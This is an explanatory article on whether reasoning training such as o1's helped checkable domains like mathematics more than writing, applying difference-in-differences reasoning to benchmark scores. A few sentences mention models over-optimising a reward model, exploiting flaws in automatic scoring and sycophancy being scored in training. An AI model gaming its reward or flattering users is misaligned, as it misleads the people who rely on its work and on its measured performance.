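# Did reasoning training help verifiable domains most? A difference-in-differences test of AI gains by domain

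## Reasoning training and the results reported for o1

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out many intermediate steps before it gives an answer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced one named o1 on 12 September 2024 and compared it with GPT-4o, a model it had released that May. o1 scored far higher in competition mathematics and programming. On some language tasks, people who compared answers from an early version of o1 with GPT-4o's did not prefer the newer model. An explanation that quickly became popular is that AI improves fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as arithmetic or programming, rather than on tasks with no answer key, such as writing a good letter. Whether that explanation holds depends on how developers train these models and on what OpenAI measured.

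### From predicting text to answering questions

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers feed a model an enormous quantity of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might.

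Developers turn a base model into a chat model, which answers users directly, by training it further, first on questions paired with good answers and then on human preferences between answers. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on the same Llama base, responded to the same prompt with only Bush's name and dates in office. GPT-4o is also a chat model.

A model can answer a hard question at once, or it can first write down its working, which researchers call a chain of thought. The news article *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how o1-preview, the early version of o1, used a chain of thought to solve a cipher. Each letter of the message was replaced by two letters, one before it in the alphabet and one the same distance after it, so "bd" would mean "c". Most people would have to guess a rule, test it on a word, and guess again when it failed.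 A chain of thought lets the model do the same. OpenAI advised developers to budget 25,000 tokens for the reasoning alone, and charged for those tokens although users saw only a summary of them. The computation a model uses while answering is called test-time compute.

### Two kinds of reward

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1 good at this kind of working. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, usually many times, and each attempt receives a score, called the reward. An algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires only a score, rather than text to imitate as in pretraining, so the source of that score matters a great deal.

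The reward can come from an automatic check. This works well for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on an unofficial exam in the same format. Epoch AI instructs the model to finish with the word "ANSWER" and a number, then has a second model compare that number with the key. A training program can reward a model in the same way, giving 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. This is called a verifiable reward. For code, the program runs the model's software against a set of tests. Nobody has to read the working, so the reward is easy to compute, but a lucky guess or a faulty argument that reaches the right number also earns full marks.

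Many questions and requests people bring to a chatbot have no correct answer to check a response against. Lambert gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One response briskly tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. Another sympathises, suggests a single run-through and advises picking the one or two points that matter most. People can still choose between the two. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people would prefer and can therefore score any new response.

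Reinforcement learning also works without checkable answers, and developers were already using it that way before o1. But Lambert regards the reward used in preference training as at best a proxy for what people want, and warns that a model trained too hard against it can over-optimise. One known problem is a bias towards longer responses. According to Lambert, preference training mainly improves style, with a smaller gain in ability, while training with verifiable rewards improves performance in domains where answers can be checked.

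### What OpenAI disclosed about the training

OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that reinforcement learning taught the model to catch its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when one failed. It also plots o1's accuracy on AIME, which rose smoothly with the amount of reinforcement learning. This plot comes closer to an experiment than anything else in the announcement, because it varies the amount of training within one project instead of comparing two different products. Programming showed a similar gain: when OpenAI trained o1 further on programming skills, the model's rating on the contest site Codeforces rose from 1,673 to 1,807. Both results concern domains with checkable answers, and the announcement has no matching curve for writing.

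OpenAI did not publish a list of the tasks that earned rewards. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* describes rewards for desired reasoning steps and for alignment with human values, but notes that the company did not disclose the details of training. The video review *ChatGPT o1*, made within about a day of the release, cites an OpenAI video in reporting that the company had a model generate chains of thought, kept those that led to correct answers in mathematics, physics or coding, and trained on them. Both accounts are second-hand, but they make it very likely that o1 trained on checkable problems. They don't show what else it trained on or in what proportion.

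o1 may differ from GPT-4o in its training data as well as its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, the safety document for the release, lists reasoning data, scientific literature, and paywalled content and specialised archives from partners among the training material for o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. If GPT-4o was trained on less of this material, some of o1's advantage in technical subjects came from the data rather than from reinforcement learning.

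### The benchmark scores

OpenAI's comparison covered the following tests. Except for the Codeforces ratings, the figures are percentages of questions a model answered correctly on a single attempt.

| Test | What it asks | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Change, GPT-4o to o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15 hard contest problems with whole-number answers | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 | +65.1 |
| MATH | School competition problems with a short final answer | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 | +34.5 |
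| Codeforces | Programs that solve contest problems, rated on the scale for human competitors | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 | +865 |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 | +26.7 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and US history | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 | +2.8 |

OpenAI ran o1 on AIME at its highest test-time compute setting, so the score reflects lengthy reasoning during the exam as well as the training beforehand. Extra computation in the form of repeated attempts did little on its own for GPT-4o. When OpenAI chose each answer by a vote among 64 attempts, GPT-4o scored only 13.4%, compared with 83.3% for o1.

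OpenAI simulated Codeforces contests and allowed ten submissions per problem, so these results are not single-attempt scores. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. GPT-4o's rating of 808 put it in the 11th percentile of human competitors, and o1's rating of 1,673 put it in the 89th.

The MMLU scores for o1-preview and o1 may be swapped in the table. The table shows o1-preview beating the stronger o1, but OpenAI's (2024) post on o1-mini, published the same day, gives 92.3 for o1 and 90.8 for o1-preview. On those numbers, o1's gain over the 88.0 in the table would be 4.3 points instead of 2.8, which is still small compared with the other gains. The MMLU gain was broad, though, with o1 beating GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects. The GPQA gain was less even, with physics and chemistry rising much more than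 biology.

The o1-mini post reports a sharper contrast between mathematics and general knowledge. OpenAI focused this smaller model's pretraining on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), then trained it with the same reinforcement learning pipeline as o1. It scored 70.0% on AIME, close to o1, but 85.2% on MMLU, below the 88.7% the post gives for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the lower MMLU score to a lack of broad knowledge, which is plausible for a small model. The score is therefore weak evidence about how reinforcement learning affects performance in other subjects.

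Outside measurements support the mathematics results better than the science ones. *MathArena* (2025), a study of competitions as tests for AI, confirmed that AIME 2024 problems had entered training data, so results on other problems are useful. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page reports that GPT-4o scored 6% and o1-preview 31% on the mock AIME, and 51% and 82% on the hardest level of MATH. On GPQA Diamond, however, the same page reports nearly equal scores of 49% and 50%, whereas OpenAI reported a rise of more than 20 points for o1-preview. This unexplained disagreement should lower confidence in the size of the science gain.

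Mathematics scores have since reached the ceiling of these tests. In December 2026, Epoch AI listed best results of 98% on the hardest level of MATH and 100% on the mock AIME. OpenAI had reported 97.6% that September, in *GPT-6 Astra*, on the top tier of FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore built a test from 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them on a budget of $300 per problem.

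All five tests in OpenAI's table, including MMLU and GPQA, have answers that a computer can mark. The table can show that o1 gained more on some of these tests than on others, but not how those gains compare with gains on tasks without a right answer.

### The preference test

OpenAI separately compared GPT-4o with o1-preview, not the full o1 that produced the headline scores, on challenging, open-ended prompts. Its human trainers saw anonymised responses from both models to the same prompt and voted for the one they preferred. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some natural language tasks.

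OpenAI published o1-preview's win rates by domain (the share of comparisons it won) only as a chart. Two descriptions of the chart from the time agree on its direction. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that evaluators preferred GPT-4o for "personal writing", and *ChatGPT o1* puts o1-preview's win rate there below 50%. A rate below 50% means that the trainers judged o1-preview no better than GPT-4o, and perhaps somewhat worse. Unlike a rise from 9.3 to 74.4, it does not show the size of a change.

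The company repeated the exercise with o1-mini and got the same pattern, a preference for the new model in reasoning-heavy domains and none in language-focused ones. This second result is weaker evidence, since OpenAI had built o1-mini for STEM. Both new models also did especially well on mathematics, programming and complex prompts in early votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between the answers of two unnamed models, according to The Decoder's *Chatbot Arena OpenAI o1-preview and o1-mini beat the competition*. Each had just under 3,000 votes by then, too few for firm conclusions.

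From one day's results, *ChatGPT o1* concludes that domains without clearly right and wrong answers to learn from will take far longer to improve, and it calls personal writing "the giveaway". Yet the reviewer was also impressed that o1's gains reached subjects such as law, and would have doubted that the method was new if only STEM scores had risen. These two observations are in tension. They leave open whether domains with checkable answers gained more from reasoning training and, if so, whether they gained more because their answers are checkable.

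## The difference-in-differences argument and its premises

Testing whether checkable domains gained more from reasoning training requires comparing the change in mathematics or code with the change in another domain. Economists often make this kind of comparison with a method called difference-in-differences, because governments rarely run experiments with their policies. The method takes the change in a group that a policy affected, the treated group, and subtracts the change over the same period in a comparison group that the policy did not affect. Economists have worked out in some detail when this subtraction gives misleading results, and most of their findings also apply to language models.

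### A minimum wage and two states

On 1 April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. *Minimum Wages and Employment* (Card and Krueger, 1994) surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the rise and again seven to eight months after. Conventional theory predicted that the New Jersey restaurants would cut staff. The table gives the average number of workers per restaurant, counting each part-time worker as half.

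| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |

Employment at New Jersey's restaurants hardly changed after the minimum wage rose, and it was then almost the same as at Pennsylvania's. But Pennsylvania's restaurants had shrunk, probably because the regional economy was getting worse. If New Jersey's restaurants would have shrunk by the same amount under the old law, the higher minimum wage raised employment by about 2.75 workers per restaurant.

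The argument depends heavily on that assumption, and Card and Krueger tested it with a second comparison group, the New Jersey restaurants that already paid $5 or more and so should have been little affected by the new law. These restaurants lost about 2.2 workers each, compared with 2.3 in Pennsylvania on the same count, so two quite different comparison groups gave nearly the same result.

### The formula applied to o1

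The calculation is

> estimate = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

For o1, the treatment is reasoning training, GPT-4o is "before" and o1 is "after". Domains take the place of states. With AIME as the treated domain and MMLU as the comparison, OpenAI's scores give

> (74.4 − 9.3) − (90.8 − 88.0) = 65.1 − 2.8 = 62.3 points

If OpenAI's table did swap the MMLU scores of o1 and o1-preview, the estimate is 60.8.

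However, MMLU is a poor stand-in for a domain without checkable answers, because it has an answer key too. A developer could reward a model for correct answers to MMLU-style questions as easily as for correct answers in contest mathematics. The 62.3 points may help explain why hard contest problems gained more than general knowledge did, but they are almost no evidence about writing.

### Five premises

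Reading 62.3 points, or any number like it, as the effect of reasoning training on a checkable domain requires the following premises.

1. The training rewarded tasks in the treated domain and none in the comparison domain.
2. Nothing else that affects the scores changed between the two models.
3. Without reasoning training, the scores in both domains would have changed by the same amount. This is the parallel trends assumption.
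4. Training on the rewarded tasks did not affect performance in the comparison domain. In other words, there was no spillover.
5. A one-point gain means the same amount of improvement in both domains.

*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) treats parallel trends as the key assumption. A treatment's effect is the difference between the treated group's outcome and the outcome it would have had without treatment, which nobody can observe. Under parallel trends, that unobserved outcome equals the treated group's starting point plus the comparison group's change. For AIME, that gives 9.3 + 2.8 = 12.1. Accepting 62.3 points as the effect therefore means accepting that a successor to GPT-4o built without reasoning training would have scored about 12% on AIME. That figure is plausible, but a small gain on law and history questions is weak evidence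 for it.

If reasoning training were the only difference between GPT-4o and o1, parallel trends would hold automatically, because without that training scores in both domains would have stayed the same. The assumption matters because successive commercial models almost always differ in several ways. For instance, o1 may have had different training data. Such a difference doesn't bias the estimate if it raises scores in both domains equally, because it cancels in the subtraction.

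Roth and colleagues also require that the treatment had no effect before it began. For language models, this means that the "before" model must have had no reasoning training. But Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek's chat model, V3, was trained partly using an early version of the company's reasoning model, R1. Subtracting V3's scores from R1's would therefore understate the effect of reasoning training.

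### What the estimate contains when a premise fails

It helps to write each change as a sum:

> change in the rewarded domain = effect of reasoning training + other changes there
>
> change in the comparison domain = spillover + other changes there

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives

> estimate = effect on the rewarded domain − spillover to the comparison domain + (other changes in the rewarded domain − other changes in the comparison domain)

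Under parallel trends the bracket is zero, so the estimate equals the effect minus the spillover. *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) proves this for policies whose effects cross borders. The error has the opposite sign to the spillover, so the estimate is too small if the policy also helps the neighbours and too large if it harms them.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much each failure can change the result. Suppose reasoning training raises a mathematics score by 30 points, and general improvements between the two models raise every score by 5.

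| What happens | Change in mathematics | Change in writing | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five premises hold | 35 | 5 | 30 |
| Developers also reward writing, which gains 20 | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| New data adds 10 more points to mathematics | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| New data adds 10 more points to writing | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Training on mathematics helps writing by 10 | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Training on mathematics harms writing by 10 | 35 | −5 | 40 |
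| The writing test registers only half of any improvement | 35 | 2.5 | 32.5 |

The true effect on mathematics is 30 points in every row. Two rows have identical scores, 35 and 15, although reasoning training made the model a better writer in only one of them. No analysis of those four test scores could tell the two cases apart without other evidence, such as a record of the training data or an experiment.

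In the row where writing gets worse, the loss looks like a benefit to mathematics. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) makes the same point about the minimum wage. In principle, New Jersey's law could have reduced employment in both states, and the estimate would still have been positive if employment fell more in Pennsylvania. The case of o1 is less extreme because its AIME score clearly rose. But evaluators preferred GPT-4o for personal writing, so part of any gap between mathematics and writing could be a decline in writing.

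Failures of this kind are unlikely to account for the whole 62.3 points. Other changes would have to favour AIME over MMLU by more than 60 points, and OpenAI's plot shows AIME accuracy rising as the amount of reinforcement learning increases. The size of the estimate is much less certain than its sign. GPT-4o already scored 88.0 on MMLU, so o1 could gain at most 12 points there. Given the gain on AIME, the estimate could not have fallen below 53.1, however much reasoning training improved general knowledge.

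### Choosing a comparison that training did not reach

The obvious response to spillover is to pick a comparison domain far from mathematics. Butts describes a case where the distance of the comparison group seems to have decided the result. The US government's Empowerment Zones gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods. One study compared the zones with rejected applicant areas, most of them far away, and found significant reductions in poverty. Another used areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. If the zones also helped the areas just outside them, that would explain both results.

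Domains present the same dilemma. Physics resembles mathematics, so the two might well have improved together without reasoning training, as the parallel trends assumption requires. For the same reason, a model that learns to reason about mathematics will probably get better at physics. Poetry is less exposed to that spillover, but there is also less reason to think that it was improving in parallel with mathematics beforehand. Butts's solution is to use only comparison units beyond the distance at which spillovers stop. The distance between poetry and algebra is much harder to measure than the distance between two neighbourhoods, and since one set of parameters produces a model's answers in every domain, perhaps spillovers affect every domain to some extent.

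Another method corrects for unequal trends by calculating the same difference for a second pair of models, an older and a newer chat model with no reasoning training between them. Suppose that in this pair mathematics gains 15 points and writing 5, a difference of 10. If the pair with reasoning training shows gains of 45 and 5, a difference of 40, then subtracting 10 from 40 gives 30, the correct answer in the invented example. Economists call this a triple difference. It allows mathematics to improve faster than writing for reasons other than reasoning training, provided that those reasons add the same extra gain in both pairs.

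A triple difference does not remove spillover, though. *Three's a crowd* (De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi, 2026) proves that it still equals the effect minus the spillover onto untreated units. The paper estimates that tax credits for firms in selected industries around the ports of Campania, Italy, raised employment by about 6.8% in those firms and by 3.8% in industries the credits did not target. The ordinary triple difference therefore understates the benefit to the targeted firms. The paper's corrected method needs another group in the same place that neither the policy nor its spillover reaches. For a language model, this again raises the problem of finding a domain that reasoning training does not affect, even indirectly.

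### From a larger gain to the reason for it

People draw two conclusions from o1. The first is that reasoning training helped rewarded domains more than others. The second is that it helped them more because their answers are checkable. These conclusions require different evidence.

Spillover does not undermine the claim that rewarded domains gained more. *Factorial Difference-in-Differences* (Xu, Zhao and Ding, 2024) studies events that reach every unit, leaving no untouched comparison group. Its main example is China's Great Famine of 1958 to 1961, which raised mortality both in counties with strong social ties and in counties with weak ones. In such cases, given parallel trends, the estimate is the difference between the event's effects on the two groups. Reasoning training also reached every domain, because it changed the parameters behind every answer o1 gives. In the invented example,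 training on mathematics raises mathematics scores by 30 points and writing scores by 10. The estimate of 20 therefore understates the effect on mathematics, but it correctly measures how much more the training helped mathematics than writing.

The claim about checkability is harder to support. Mortality rose less in the Chinese counties with more social capital, which researchers measured by the density of genealogy books. Social ties may have helped people survive, or those counties may have been richer or better governed. Xu and colleagues call the difference between the groups effect modification, and reserve causal moderation for cases where the grouping factor itself alters the event's effect. Inferring causal moderation from effect modification requires an extra assumption, that no unobserved factor is linked to both social capital and the change in mortality. They describe this assumption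 as strong and untestable. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017) frames the issue as whether intervening to change the grouping factor would also change the treatment's effect.

Mathematics differs from letter-writing in many ways besides having an answer key. Its problems break into steps, which suits a chain of thought. AI companies care a great deal about mathematics and may have spent more on it. GPT-4o was also bad at AIME and already quite good at letters. Any of these differences could produce a larger gain in mathematics even if answer keys had no effect.

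Addressing this worry has made one published result look weaker. Gruber (1994) tested whether US employers passed the cost of compulsory maternity insurance on to the workers most likely to use it, and the triple difference suggested that they could. *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Caron, 2025) reanalysed the data with an estimator that adjusts for other characteristics that might make a group more sensitive to the law. This gave weaker evidence that belonging to the targeted group was itself the cause, since personal or job characteristics may have accounted for some of the difference.

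A better test of checkability would hold the subject constant, much as Card and Krueger compared high-wage and low-wage restaurants within New Jersey. Some mathematics problems end in a number, while others ask for a proof in ordinary prose, which is harder to mark automatically. If checkability drives the gains, reasoning training should improve results more on numerical problems than on proofs, and the difference should exceed any found between two ordinary chat models. This third contrast removes the differences between mathematics and writing, although proofs are also longer than numerical answers and may be harder in other ways.

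A factorial experiment, which would test every combination of subject and reward type, would be cleaner. A developer could train copies of one model on the same mathematics problems, scoring some copies against the answer key and others with a reward model that never sees the key. The developer would then do the same with writing tasks that can be checked automatically, such as those with a word limit and a required rhyme scheme. Because the developer chooses the reward, a larger gain under automatic checks could not be due to the subject.

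### A handful of domains

Even if all the premises held, it would be difficult to say how precise the estimate is. In this argument, reasoning training varies only between whole domains, and there are very few of them. MMLU's thousands of questions make its average score quite reliable, but they don't increase the number of domains being compared.

*Inference with few treated units* (2025) works through the smallest case, with one treated cluster and one comparison cluster, each containing many individuals. Everyone in a cluster shares whatever else happened to that cluster, which statisticians call a shock. A standard analysis of the individuals then estimates

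> effect of the treatment + shock to the treated cluster − shock to the comparison cluster

Adding individuals makes the estimate of this sum more precise but doesn't make the shocks smaller. For o1, a shock could be a new collection of contest problems in the training data. With enough questions, the 62.3-point estimate could have a very narrow margin of error and still be far from the effect of reasoning training.

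Card and Krueger's study has the same limitation, with hundreds of restaurants but only two states. They mention one possible shock, a larger rise in unemployment in New Jersey than in Pennsylvania during 1992, which would tend to reduce employment in New Jersey and make their estimate too low. Their comparison within New Jersey is valuable partly because a statewide shock cannot explain a difference between restaurants in the same state.

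o1's scores differ widely even within one subject. With MATH instead of AIME as the treated domain and MMLU still as the comparison, the estimate drops from 62.3 to 31.7. Part of the reason is that GPT-4o had less room to improve on MATH, but a method that gives answers this far apart for the same subject and the same two models needs more than one test on each side.

Roth and colleagues warn that the usual standard errors assume many treated and many untreated clusters, and can perform poorly otherwise. One alternative is a permutation test, which recalculates the estimate under every possible assignment of the "treated" label. With two rewarded domains and three comparison domains, there are ten possible assignments. If reasoning training did nothing and every assignment was equally likely, the real one would give the largest estimate one time in ten, so even that result could not meet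 the usual 5% standard. With three domains on each side, there are 20 assignments, and only the largest estimate would just meet the standard.

Another approach is to report a range of estimates based on how far the trends could have departed from parallel. Roth and colleagues describe methods that assume the trends diverged no more after the treatment than they ever did before it. If the gains in mathematics and general knowledge between earlier chat models had never differed by more than 15 points (an invented figure), the estimate of 62.3 would become a range from 47.3 to 77.3. This is less impressive than a narrow margin of error, but it better reflects what two domains can establish.

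### The nearest existing analysis

No study appears to have run this test formally on reasoning training. The closest is an analysis Epoch AI published almost a year after o1's release, which compared reasoning models with their likely non-reasoning counterparts on the benchmarks in its collection. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks and rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others.

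That is good evidence that the gains were broad, but it is not a difference-in-differences estimate, because Epoch AI did not compare rewarded domains with a control group or try to separate reasoning training from other changes. Some of the pairs are also guesses. For example, OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 may have been built on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o.

Epoch AI tentatively suggests that ease of verification explains part of the pattern. Reasoning models far exceeded the earlier trend on its mock AIME and barely improved on a test of creative fiction, which fits that explanation. But they also barely improved on GeoBench, where the task is to identify where a photograph was taken. A program can mark those answers by measuring the distance to the right spot, so a checkable answer was not sufficient for a large gain. The models may have been limited by their ability to interpret images,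 or developers may never have trained them on the task. The explanation also fits AidanBench poorly. That benchmark tests creative, open-ended answers, yet o1 and several other reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a chat model known for its writing that had probably used more training compute.

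## What makes a domain verifiable

The first premise, that reasoning training rewarded the treated domain and not the comparison domain, is hard to check because OpenAI did not list the tasks it rewarded. People usually infer that it rewarded mathematics and code, which they consider verifiable, but not writing, which they don't. One weakness of this inference is that people use "verifiable" for at least three different properties.

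### Three meanings of "verifiable"

In discussions of training, a task is verifiable if a program can compute the reward for each attempt. In discussions of benchmarks, it is verifiable if a program can score the test. In everyday use, it is verifiable if a person can easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

Any automatic benchmark score could in principle serve as a training reward, but training requires scoring far more answers and makes flaws in the scoring more harmful. AIME has only 15 problems, which is enough for a rough test of a finished model. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) scored roughly 317,000 attempts to train one fairly small model on trivia (1,240 steps of 32 questions, with eight attempts at each). Training also reinforces whatever scores well, so a model can learn to exploit a flaw that would only slightly distort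 a benchmark result.

Tasks that people can judge easily are not always easy to check automatically, and vice versa. Most people can tell within minutes whether a website works, but it is hard to write a program that checks everything they would notice. A program with the answer key can tell whether 204 is the right answer to an AIME problem, even though most people couldn't work that out themselves.

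*Rethinking verifiability*, a researcher's blog post, separates problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests, from problems that a program can check only with extra information, such as contest mathematics with known answers. For the second kind, verifiability depends on the dataset as much as on the subject. History and geography are therefore risky comparisons, as is MMLU, because a program can grade the answers when the dataset includes an answer key.

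Automatic checks also vary in quality. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) lists five types: comparing mathematical expressions, matching an answer, running code, running an engineering solver, and judging meaning, the category it uses for healthcare. The paper counts healthcare as hard to verify because a person or another model must judge the answer. But it adds that the programs that check answers in more structured fields are often fragile and slow.

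### The verifier's law

The best-known statement that verifiability predicts progress is the "verifier's law", which the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Wei begins with tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku. Other tasks are the reverse. It can take longer to check every claim in an essay than to write it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. According to the law, the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

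1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions to the same problem, rather than only pass or fail them.

This describes a good training reward. Wei equates being able to verify solutions with being able to build a reinforcement learning environment, and argues that a neural network learns most when it receives many updates that each carry a lot of information. In Wei's law, "verifiable" therefore has to mean that solutions can be checked in a way that works for training. A reader can recognise a good letter in a minute, but that is too slow for training, and another reader might disagree.

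Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which weakens this evidence considerably. If nearly all popular benchmarks are checkable, then nearly all solved benchmarks will be checkable too, whatever caused the progress. The evidence lacks a comparison group of benchmarks that are hard to check.

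Another of Wei's examples is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions to a single problem, scores them automatically and builds on the best. One problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. AlphaEvolve is good evidence that an automatic score is useful, but provides no comparison with tasks that lack one.

The prediction that AI will solve all solvable, checkable tasks is also hard to refute, because a defender can always say that an unsolved task needs more time. The claim about ease of training is more testable because it implies that, other things being equal, a checkable task gains more than a less checkable one from the same amount of training.

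The difference-in-differences argument depends on which tasks developers actually rewarded in training. Even if the law is true, it describes only which tasks they could reward. Developers can reward tasks that have no answer key. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, and used the score as a reward in training. Developers can also ignore tasks that have an answer key, as may have happened with GeoBench.

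### Separating checkable answers from explicit steps

Mathematics problems have answer keys, but they also tend to require many explicit intermediate steps on which the final answer depends. These steps alone could explain a gap between mathematics and writing, especially since asking an ordinary chat model to write a chain of thought helps mainly with mathematical and symbolic tasks.

Zhang, Xiao and Cao (2025), in *Long or short CoT?*, compared long and short reasoning in five models that normally reason at length. They cut the reasoning short by filling in the reasoning section with a sentence saying that it was finished. Long reasoning raised accuracy by up to 20% on mathematics and knowledge-based reasoning, with gains of about 16% on AIME 2025 and 8% on GPQA. On tasks such as poetry and film recommendation, the gain was marginal, and long reasoning sometimes made the answers worse.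 These results fit the idea that steps matter, but they don't rule out verifiable rewards as the explanation, because the models may reason best about the kinds of problem that their training covered.

It is more informative to look for tasks that have one property without the other.

| | Needs many explicit steps | Needs few or no explicit steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Has an answer key** | Competition mathematics | Short factual recall |
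| **Has no answer key** | Medical or legal analysis, graded with a rubric | Personal writing |

If answer keys explain o1's gains, factual recall should have improved a lot and medical analysis much less. If explicit steps explain them, the opposite should be true.

### Factual recall

OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark consists of about 4,000 factual questions with short answers. A second model compares each response with the reference answer, so the scoring is automatic. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports that GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and o1-preview 42.7%, a gain of 4.5 points. This gain may slightly overstate o1-preview's advantage, since OpenAI wrote the questions to be hard for GPT-4o. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), a similar test in Chinese, also shows a gain of 4.5 points, from 59.3% to 63.8%.

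On AIME, the same two models differ by 35.3 points. Using SimpleQA as the comparison domain gives

> (44.6 − 9.3) − (42.7 − 38.2) = 35.3 − 4.5 = 30.8 points

Both tests have answer keys, so automatic scoring can't account for these 30.8 points. A lack of room for improvement, which was a serious problem with MMLU, can't account for them either, because GPT-4o got more than 60% of SimpleQA wrong.

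The share of correct answers doesn't show how often a model declines to answer instead of answering wrongly. o1-preview declined 9.2% of the questions and answered 48.1% wrongly, compared with 1.0% and 60.8% for GPT-4o. If a wrong answer is considered worse than no answer, the improvement is larger than the 4.5-point rise in correct answers. The same pattern was stronger in the smaller models. o1-mini declined 28.5% of the questions, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o-mini, but its share of correct answers was slightly lower, at 8.1% against 8.6%.

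Later models follow a similar pattern. The table shows percentages from OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test code and results. For o1 and newer models, OpenAI used a 500-question version of MATH.

| Model | Type | SimpleQA | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Chat | 40.1 | 75.9 | 53.1 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 42.6 | 96.4 | 75.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Chat | 41.6 | 82.1 | 66.3 |
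| o3 | Reasoning | 49.4 | 97.8 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | Chat | 62.5 | 87.1 | 69.5 |

GPT-4.5, which never had o3's reasoning training, beats o3 by 13.1 points on SimpleQA, a recall test, and trails it by 10.7 points on MATH. GPT-4.5 probably does better on recall because it is a larger model and stores more facts. Longer reasoning doesn't close o3's recall gap. Going from low to high effort raised o3's GPQA score from 78.6% to 83.4%, but its SimpleQA score fell from 49.4% to 48.6%.

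Ma and Hewitt rewarded factual recall, which a defender of the verifier's law could say OpenAI may never have done. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. A response earned 1 point if it exactly matched the reference answer and 0.5 if it only contained it. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the model's extracted answer contained a correct one.

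| Test | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 70.0 | +9.9 |
| Natural Questions (real Google searches) | 30.7 | 34.9 | +4.2 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 25.5 | 27.6 | +2.1 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.1 | +0.6 |

Training with a verifiable reward improved factual recall, but only modestly on the kind of question used in training and hardly at all on SimpleQA. Exact matches on TriviaQA rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, probably because the model also learned to give its answers in the expected form.

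The training algorithm suggests why an answer key might help less with recall. For each question, the model makes eight attempts, and the algorithm computes

> advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the eight attempts

The algorithm reinforces attempts with a positive advantage. If all eight attempts are wrong and equally well formatted, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model may eventually find a working method for a hard mathematics problem by trying different ones, but if it has never stored the year of an obscure award, it can only guess, even with more attempts.

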